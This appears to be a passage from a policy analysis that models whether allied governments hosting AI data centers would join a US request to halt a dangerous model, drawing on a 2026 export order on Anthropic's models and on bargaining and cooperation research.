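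An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, claiming the order exceeded the government's powers. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler later told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). CyberScoop quotes Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, on "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

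These doubts would matter to a host. If Washington had asked Portugal to help enforce the June order, the Portuguese government's lawyers could have cited American lawyers who thought it might be illegal. US officials also might not show a host all their evidence at first, since they initially told Anthropic so little, though they would have more reason to share it if they needed the host's help.

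### How access returned

Technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce officials on 15 June. Later that week Amodei met President Trump at the G7 summit in France, and Trump said afterwards that he no longer considered the company a national security threat, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases.

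Access came back in stages:

| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Users worldwide | Selected partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Listed US organizations |
| From 1 July | Users worldwide | Listed US organizations; Anthropic still arranging access for other partners |

Lutnick's letter of 26 June let foreign employees of Anthropic and the listed organizations use Mythos 5. Axios reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the license requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

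Anthropic promised Washington that it would give officials early access to its most capable models, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks and provide computing power for government testing. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result "a fragile truce".

The license requirement lasted 18 days, so a host that spent three weeks studying a request to help enforce it would have had nothing left to enforce. Governments that watched this have some reason to wait next time, at least if they can't see the danger for themselves. But waiting could be a mistake, because the attack on Hugging Face a month later was real and lasted only six days.

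### What allied governments asked for

Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House to restore British access, according to *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026). Within days, a source told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment for Britain, according to *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026). Administration officials indicated that they were more likely to lift the restrictions for everyone than for particular allies, and they did lift the restrictions on Fable 5 for everyone.

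The claim that Britain made a request comes from unnamed sources. vc.ru's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable* reports that Starmer's spokesman denied it to Politico. The denial may mean only that Britain made no formal request. The article also cites an American official who told the New York Post that exempting even G7 allies would make no sense.

The European Commission responded publicly on Sunday, two days after the order. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, accepted that the new generation of models raises "serious cybersecurity concerns", according to CNA's *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*. But he said measures against them "should not be discriminatory against partners", and that the episode showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty. The Commission also thought EU laws on AI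 and cybersecurity could help it manage such risks on its own terms, Euronews (2026) reports.

Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). The Commission then held talks with the White House about access.

One of the EU's interests was access to Mythos 5. Just before the order, Anthropic had been discussing access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which would help the Commission assess an American warning about a hacking model. The Next Web lists ENISA among the bodies that lost access, but ENISA probably never had any. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos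 access* (2026).

National politicians were harsher. IAPP quotes Gabriel Attal, a centrist candidate for the French presidency, saying that "the AI wars have started", while Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the left spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." The far-right leaders Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands also called for European AI, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). If the French government had helped enforce the order, it would have faced criticism from left-wing, centrist and far-right politicians.

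IAPP's commentary makes the more substantive objection that the order sorted people by nationality rather than by how dangerous they were. If Anthropic had been able to separate its users, an American criminal would have kept access while British banks defending their own systems would have lost it.

None of the accounts cited here describes a reaction from a Gulf government. This is only weak evidence of indifference, because the coverage is mostly European and American, and Gulf rulers could have complained in private. Abu Dhabi had some reason to care, since its fund MGX owned shares in Anthropic. But it was also seeking the easier chip access that Washington granted in July, so a public complaint in June would have been badly timed.

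### Why a request to a host would be different

Anthropic carried out the June order alone, so allies had no action to join. Britain and the Commission never had to choose whether to help, and they reacted as customers who had lost a product. Britain's lobbying does not amount to a refusal to cooperate, since Starmer might have lobbied just as hard for British access while agreeing to close a data center.

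The Commission mainly objected to treating foreigners worse than Americans. That objection would be much weaker in a real emergency if Washington halted a dangerous model for everyone. Europeans could hardly call that discrimination, and Regnier had already accepted that such models can be dangerous. They would be much less receptive to a request that let American companies keep the model while European ones lost it.

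Future action would be harder for Washington in some ways than it was in June. Key points out that Fable 5 had been available for only a few days, so few organizations depended on it. Halting a model that ministries and hospitals had used for a year would do far more damage. Washington would also be asking the host state to take part in the shutdown, and the host's ministers would have to answer for it at home.

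The evidence would also matter more. In June nobody could point to a victim, and the developer denied that there was a serious problem. Britain was unusually well placed to judge, because its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The accounts don't report that Britain publicly took a side. If Washington had shown Britain the Amazon report and asked for a shutdown, AISI's experts might well have found it unconvincing, but they could have confirmed the danger just as quickly after a visible attack.

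The strongest lesson is probably that allies want access to models. British officials reportedly spent their weekend asking for access to two models that had been out for three days, and the Commission raised the matter with the White House. Washington gave them nothing because it needed nothing from them. If Washington needed Norway to stop a workload in Narvik, it could offer Norwegian agencies early access to the developer's next model, or a guarantee that an older one would stay available. So an ally that began by bargaining over access could still join, though perhaps too late.

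### What has changed since June

The US government has continued to decide who gets new models first. According to Mayer Brown, a second developer agreed on 26 June, at the government's request, to release its new models initially to a small group of partners.

In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to vetted American organizations, and Britain's AISI did not get to test it beforehand. British officials suspected that Washington was behind this but couldn't confirm it, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. OpenAI had given AISI early access to its Astra model, released the same month.

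The suspicion was at least partly right. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg report, confirmed later in September that the administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. The request came from the White House's cybersecurity office, according to Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ*. In October the White House restored Britain's access after lobbying by its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, citing The Telegraph.

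This dispute was smaller than the one in June but is more relevant to a future request based on secret evidence. AISI would check an American warning for British ministers. If US officials had asked Britain to act against Mythos 5.1 in September, the British government would have had no tests of its own to rely on, partly because of US policy. The reversal also shows that British lobbying sometimes works, which gives Britain a reason to bargain with Washington rather than defy it when they disagree.

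Most of the other reactions are still studies or plans. In August, the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government, ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest AI models, according to Minval Politika, which cites the Financial Times. Narayan planned to argue in an October speech that Britain should develop more of its own AI technology.

The EU is considering laws that would triple its data center capacity within five to seven years and seek €120 billion of investment in chips by 2035. DigiconAsia reports that negotiations between the European Parliament and the member states should take 18 to 24 months, so the laws are very unlikely to take effect before the end of 2027. The June order strengthened the case for them but probably didn't prompt them, since the Commission was already worried about depending on American technology.

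So far, allies have complained about their dependence on American AI but have done little to reduce it. The reports don't mention any allied government that cancelled a contract with an American developer because of the order. Several European governments joined Washington's Pax Silica coalition in the same month as the order, and Nscale signed its largest deal with Anthropic in August, two months after Anthropic's models went offline.

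## Estimating each host's answer

A host government can roughly calculate what a shutdown would cost it, but it can only guess at the disaster that the shutdown might prevent. One inequality puts both on the same scale. The host joins if

p × d × H + L + B > C + S

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | How likely the host thinks a disaster is if nobody acts |
| d | The share of that danger which the host's own action would remove |
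| H | What the disaster would cost the host |
| L | What the host expects to lose through American penalties if it refuses |
| B | What it expects to gain as a reward for joining |
| C | What the shutdown costs it |
| S | The political cost of obeying Washington |

p and d lie between 0 and 1, and the other terms are in dollars. S has no market price, so it stands for the sum a government would give up to avoid angering voters or making customers doubt its independence.

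The figures below are for reasoning about which terms matter and are not forecasts. Most of the uncertainty is in H, set here at $500 billion, roughly the annual GDP of Norway or the Emirates.

### A month's halt and a permanent closure

If Washington asked Abu Dhabi to halt 200 MW at Stargate UAE for 30 days, C would be at most about $330 million, based on the annual revenue of $20 million per megawatt that Humain's partner expects. If the halt removed a tenth of the danger, joining would be worth p × 0.1 × $500 billion, or p × $50 billion, leaving out L, B and S for now. This exceeds $330 million once p is above about 0.7%, so a government that saw a 1% chance of disaster should agree.

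Closing a 1 GW site for good would cost $100 billion, which is five years' revenue at the same rate. Even if Abu Dhabi were certain of disaster, closing the site would save it only $50 billion, so no value of p would justify it. If the closure removed the whole danger, the break-even p would be 20%.

| What the host gives up | C | d | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 MW for 30 days | $0.33 billion | 0.1 | 0.7% |
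| 200 MW for 30 days | $0.33 billion | 0.01 | 6.6% |
| 1 GW for 30 days | $1.6 billion | 0.1 | 3.3% |
| 1 GW for five years | $100 billion | 0.1 | None |
| 1 GW for five years | $100 billion | 1 | 20% |

The exact monthly income hardly matters. If Abu Dhabi received only half of the $330 million, the break-even p would fall from 0.7% to 0.3%, a difference too small for any minister to judge. The length of the halt and the effect of the government's action matter much more. Extending the halt from one month to five years multiplies C by about 60, and a government that thinks its action would remove 1% of the danger instead of 10% needs to be ten times as sure that the danger is real.

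The $100 billion is probably too high, because it is revenue rather than profit and G42 could rent the chips to somebody else. If a new tenant moved in after six months, C would be about $10 billion and the break-even p would be 20%, even with d at 0.1. A host should therefore find it much easier to drop one developer permanently than to close a site permanently.

Ministers may also count money they have already spent. The Emirati AI minister, Omar Al Olama, expected the campus to cost more than $30 billion to build (Cabral, 2026, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*). Strictly, this shouldn't be added to the lost revenue, because the buildings cost the same whether or not they are used. But Al Olama presented the project as proof of the country's ambitions, so closing it would be embarrassing, and that embarrassment belongs in S.

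C also includes the loss of the host's own use of the halted model. On 2 November 2026 ADNOC, the Emirati state oil company, agreed with OpenAI and G42 to use OpenAI's models for planning production, transport and sales, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). ADNOC hopes to prepare plans in hours instead of months. Saudi Arabia could come to depend on xAI, since they plan to deploy Grok across the kingdom, according to Observer's *Humain CEO Tareq Amin Injects $3B Into Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). This loss belongs in C only if the model would keep working if the host refused to help Washington.

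### How much of the danger the host can remove

Reading d as the host's share of the world's chips would make it tiny for every country here. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute in one year, out of almost $1 trillion worldwide. If the danger is that a developer will train a better model somewhere, a halt in Portugal would remove almost none of that danger.

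If one dangerous copy is running in Riyadh and only the Saudi government can stop it, d is close to 1 even if the site is small. If other copies are running in three countries and nobody is stopping them, d is close to 0. To estimate d, the host has to know where else the model is running and what the other governments will do. It can't learn this from its own records, and Washington is more likely to know both.

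H varies just as much, because it counts only the host's own losses. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which hit companies elsewhere, might cost the Emirates or Norway very little. With H at $1 billion and d at 0.1, even the 30-day halt of 200 MW would not be justified at any value of p. A host might well still help after such an attack, but mainly to keep Washington's goodwill.

### Penalties and rewards

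For the Gulf states, L can exceed C, the cost of a short halt. Suppose a refusal brought a one-in-five chance that Washington would delay the remaining 800 MW of Stargate UAE for a year. The delay would cost $16 billion in revenue, so L would be $3.2 billion, about ten times C. Abu Dhabi would then join even if it thought there was no danger, unless it put the political cost of joining above $2.9 billion.

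Saudi Arabia is in a similar position. Semafor reported that Humain expected to need 400,000 advanced chips over four years, when it had approval for 35,000. At the revenue per chip that Together AI expects, the other 365,000 would bring in about $15 billion a year. A 5% chance of losing them for one year is an expected loss of about $760 million. A 30-day halt of the 50 MW that Humain has set aside for an American client would cost at most $82 million.

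These numbers depend on whether Washington would carry out its threat, and there is some reason to doubt that it would. EnterpriseAM points out that the Emirates invest heavily in American AI developers and that AI is supporting the US stock market, which gives the administration an incentive to keep supplying chips. Hdeel Abdelhady, a Washington lawyer who specialises in export controls, told the outlet that outsiders don't know how the two countries' agreements on investment, security and chips are linked. Emirati officials presumably know more, but they can't be sure either.

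L also falls when Washington asks for too much. The threat to withhold chips works because the host wants to keep building. If Washington asks the host to close Stargate UAE for good, the host has much less use for the chips, so L falls as C rises.

Using the threat makes S higher the next time. Just Security argues that countries which depend on American or Chinese AI need strategies to reduce that dependence, because it gives the supplier leverage by itself. Each time Washington punishes a host, others have more reason to reduce their own dependence.

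The balance could also shift as more compute moves abroad. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that host states may gain leverage over American decisions, which they could use in a diplomatic dispute, and that the cost of relocating would make this hard to undo. A host with that leverage could demand a larger B.

### The value of waiting

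The inequality models the decision as now or never. Often the host can instead wait a few days and learn more, which keeps it from acting on a false alarm, but the disaster may happen while it waits.

Suppose three days of investigation would settle whether the danger is real, and let q be the share of the danger that would arrive during those days. If L and B stay the same, waiting is better when

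(1 − p) × (C + S) > p × q × d × H

The left side is the expected saving from not halting a harmless system, and the right side is the expected damage during the wait. With p at 5%, C at $330 million, S at zero and d × H at $50 billion, the saving is $314 million. In an attack that lasts six days, about half the harm might come in the first three. Waiting would then cost $1.25 billion, more than the saving, so the host should act at once. For a training run that might produce a dangerous model next year, q could be 2%. Waiting would then cost $50 million, less than the saving, so the host should investigate.

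A host that can wait therefore needs a stronger belief before it will act immediately. In this example, the threshold rises from 0.7% to 1.3% when q is 50%, and to about 25% when q is 2%. A government that delays may take the danger seriously but doubt that it is urgent.

A host can also switch the machines off while it waits. Shutting down 200 MW for three days costs at most $33 million, and a training run can usually resume later because developers usually save their progress. This seems clearly better than letting a suspicious system run during the investigation, provided the host trusts Washington to let it switch the machines back on. It doesn't work for a request to hand over model weights, because the host can't undo the handover.

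Hosts may also wait for better terms. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that states first have to bargain over which agreement to make and then have to enforce it. He agrees with earlier theorists that enforcement is easier when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, because each can punish the other for cheating. But he points out that the terms then also matter for longer, which gives states more reason to hold out for better ones before they agree.

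This fits the Gulf quite well. Abu Dhabi would expect the first American request to set the pattern for later ones, so it might spend several days asking for written evidence, a time limit or an extension of G42's chip approval, even if it meant to say yes. Norway has less at stake in future requests, so it has less reason to bargain. Washington could avoid some of the delay by settling the terms before an emergency, but if Fearon is right, those talks would be slow too.

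### When hosts watch each other

A host's answer also depends on what other hosts do. In this example, two hosts each have 200 MW running the same developer's systems. Each thinks there is a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost it $500 billion, so removing the whole risk is worth $5 billion to each. A 30-day halt costs each host $0.33 billion. The table shows one host's gain or loss relative to neither host acting, and leaves out rewards, penalties and political costs.

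| Who joins | Both sites must stop | Stopping either site is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Both hosts | +$4.67 billion | +$4.67 billion |
| Only this host | −$0.33 billion | +$4.67 billion |
| Only the other host | 0 | +$5 billion |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

If each site holds a working copy of a dangerous model, both must stop. A host that joins alone pays without ending the danger, so its decision depends on how likely it thinks the other host is to join. For a short halt, a 7% chance is enough. For a permanent closure that costs $100 billion, with p at 50%, it needs a 40% chance.

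Stopping one site can be enough, for example when the developer needs both to finish a training run. Each host then prefers that the other act. In the short-halt example, a host would hold back only if it were more than 93% sure that the other would act. For the permanent closure, the threshold is 60%. If both hold back, the run continues although each wanted it stopped. If only one refuses, it might even pick up the other's tenants.

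So expectations about other hosts should matter much more for permanent measures than for a month's halt.

Related models of AI competition give similar results. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) analyses two powers that each either race towards superintelligence or pause. Each has a level of fear at which it pauses if its rival does, and a higher level at which it pauses even if the rival keeps racing. Between those levels, the two powers are in a situation called "Trust", where both would rather pause together than race but each worries about being the only one to stop. Hosts probably have two such levels as well. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its players are superpowers, which have more to gain from winning than a host such as Portugal does.

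Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two AI companies that face a shared risk of disaster if they move faster than safety research. When the risk is high enough, holding back is stable and mutual racing isn't. At intermediate risk both are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each company expects. Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for a while. By analogy, a host that can't check whether its neighbour has stopped the machines would be more reluctant to stop its own.

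Laboratory experiments on climate cooperation give some idea of how people behave in such situations. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the original version, in which groups of six players, each starting with €40, tried to collect €120 per group over ten rounds to prevent a shared loss. Only about half of the groups reached the target, even when failure meant a 90% chance of losing whatever they had kept.

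Groups are much less likely to reach a shared target when they are uncertain what it is. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an earlier experiment in which groups of ten had to buy enough poker chips between them to avoid a loss. When the groups knew the target was 150 chips, 80% succeeded. The success rate was 40% when they knew only that the target was between 145 and 155, and zero when the range was 140 to 160.

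Hurlstone and colleagues then tested whether a warning halfway through the game could restore cooperation. At the start, the 240 participants knew either that the target was exactly $120 or only that it was between $0 and $240. The warning told some of the uncertain groups that the target was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. Only the narrower warning helped, and not reliably.

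Most of these players were probably students with small sums at stake, so the percentages don't apply to governments. But the results suggest that Washington should tell each host exactly which sites have to stop. A general appeal for allies to do what they can would leave each one unsure whether its contribution mattered.

Fearon's objection to simple two-player games applies here too. In those games, both sides already know what cooperation means, but governments would first have to agree which machines to stop and for how long.

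### The likely answers

The estimates in the table are for a hypothetical case in which a host has 48 hours to stop one named workload for 30 days, and no American company can stop it. In this case, the sites now under construction are already running, which is not yet true in most of these countries. High confidence means that the answer has about a four in five chance or better of being right, medium means about two in three, and low means that the answer is only a little more likely than the alternatives. Portugal represents the EU member states because it has a large site in operation.

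| Host | Trigger | Answer | Main reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Visible harm | Join | L far exceeds C, and a few people can decide | Medium |
| UAE | Secret evidence | Delay | A few days of bargaining would probably go unpunished | Low |
| UAE | Political quarrel | Delay | S is high with its customers and the new US Congress | Medium |
| Saudi Arabia | Visible harm | Join | Humain needs many more chip licenses | Medium |
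| Saudi Arabia | Secret evidence | Join | Washington can quietly hold back the next license | Low |
| Saudi Arabia | Political quarrel | Delay | Riyadh has a stake in xAI's owner and no wish to pick sides | Low |
| UK | Visible harm | Join | Experts can check the danger, and the operator would probably cooperate | High |
| UK | Secret evidence | Delay | Ministers would want AISI to examine the evidence | Medium |
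| UK | Political quarrel | Delay | Britain wants the developers' business and can wait for US courts | Medium |
| Norway | Visible harm | Join | The alliance matters, and the Security Act gives broad powers | High |
| Norway | Secret evidence | Delay | Ministers could suspend first but would probably want their own assessment | Low |
| Norway | Political quarrel | Refuse | A quarrel gives little legal basis for an order | Low |
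| Portugal | Visible harm | Join | C is small, and national security law allows quick action | Medium |
| Portugal | Secret evidence | Delay | Courts may later ask for evidence that Washington won't release | Medium |
| Portugal | Political quarrel | Refuse | S is high, and doing nothing is enough to refuse | Medium |

On its own, the inequality would predict that more hosts join, because in most of these cases C is tiny and even a modest belief in the danger would outweigh it. The answers lean towards delay where the evidence is secret because allies took only days to act against Russia, after an attack everyone could see, but years to act against Huawei, where there was no attack to point to.

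The difference between the UAE and Saudi Arabia over secret evidence could easily change. Because the UAE has a standing status instead of licenses, it can bargain for a few days with less risk, except perhaps in the weeks before G42's approval expires in April 2027. Saudi Arabia's answer depends on the target. It would probably be slower to act against xAI, whose owner it holds shares in, than against OpenAI.

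**Norway.** The direct cost of joining would be small. OpenAI originally planned to take about half of the 230 MW at Narvik, according to Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap*. If OpenAI rented that much through Microsoft, a 30-day halt would cost about $150 million at the price Anthropic pays Nscale. There may be nothing to halt yet, since builders are due to finish three buildings with a combined 100 MW in 2027, according to *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026).

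Norway's L is small but not zero. Nscale has applied for grid capacity for a 1 GW data center in Helgeland, further south, which would need many American chips. *Nvidia's Grip on Nordic AI* (Teige 2026) describes how much say Nvidia keeps over deliveries to a Norwegian project, so pressure could come through a supplier even though Norway needs no export license. The Norwegian government would probably still care more about its defense ties.

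Because C and L are both small, most of the European answers depend on S. If Norway put the political cost of obeying at $5 billion, with H at $500 billion and d at 0.1, the break-even p would rise from 0.3% to about 10%. A visible attack would lower S and raise p, so the trigger matters more in Europe than in the Gulf.

High confidence in the estimate for **the UK** in the case of visible harm depends partly on Nscale or another operator agreeing to stop voluntarily. If the operator refused, ministers might have no power they could use within 48 hours, and the UK could delay.

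A different request would change many of these answers. If Washington asked for a permanent closure, most of the hosts that would join after visible harm would probably delay instead. Nearly all of them would at least delay if it asked for the model's weights. No host seems likely to shelter a developer openly, though the Gulf states would be the most tempted.

### What could change the answer

**Sharing evidence** raises p if the evidence is good. It can also raise d by showing the host that its territory holds the only copy Washington can't reach. For a host with C at $330 million, S at $2 billion and d × H at $50 billion, the break-even p is 4.7%. Logs that raised the host's estimate of p from 1% to 10% would therefore change its answer from no to yes.

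Sharing evidence can also work against Washington. A weak case would lower p, and Washington may not know how convincing its case looks to outsiders. Officials in Abu Dhabi who saw the evidence would be close to funds that own shares in the developers, so Washington might fear that the developer would learn of the plan before the halt.

**Compensation** lowers C, and it has precedents in other fields. Gosnell and Tavoni (2017), in *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations*, note that some countries seem to have used bilateral deals to get less motivated ones to act on climate change.

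For a short halt, though, compensation has little effect. If Washington paid the host in the example its full $330 million, the break-even p would fall only from 4.7% to 4%, because most of what the host stands to lose is political. Payment would matter more for a halt of a year or longer, but it would then amount to billions of dollars. The new Congress may not want to send public money to Abu Dhabi while it investigates the Trump family's business there. Payment could also encourage hosts to hold out for more next time.

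**A time limit with review** also lowers C, and for long halts it probably lowers it more than any payment would. A 30-day limit reduces an open-ended loss to a month's rent. It may also lower S, since a minister can defend a 30-day suspension more easily than a closure.

The limit fails if the host expects Washington to keep extending the halt. If the chance of renewal each month were 90%, the halt would last ten months on average, C for 200 MW would rise from $330 million to $3.3 billion, and the break-even p with S at zero would rise from 0.7% to 6.6%. The limit is more credible if the halt ends automatically unless the host agrees to extend it. Washington may resist that, because the model could still be dangerous after 30 days.

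**A promise of restored access** offsets the part of C that comes from losing the model. Early access to the developer's next model would also add to B.

Such a promise is easy to make, but hosts have reason to doubt it because Washington changed course more than once in 2026 on who could use Anthropic's models. The developer might also be unable to make the model safe enough to return. And if everyone will get the model back, as everyone did with Fable 5, the promise gives a host no reason to help. Washington would have to offer the helpers something the others don't get, and the others would probably call that discrimination.
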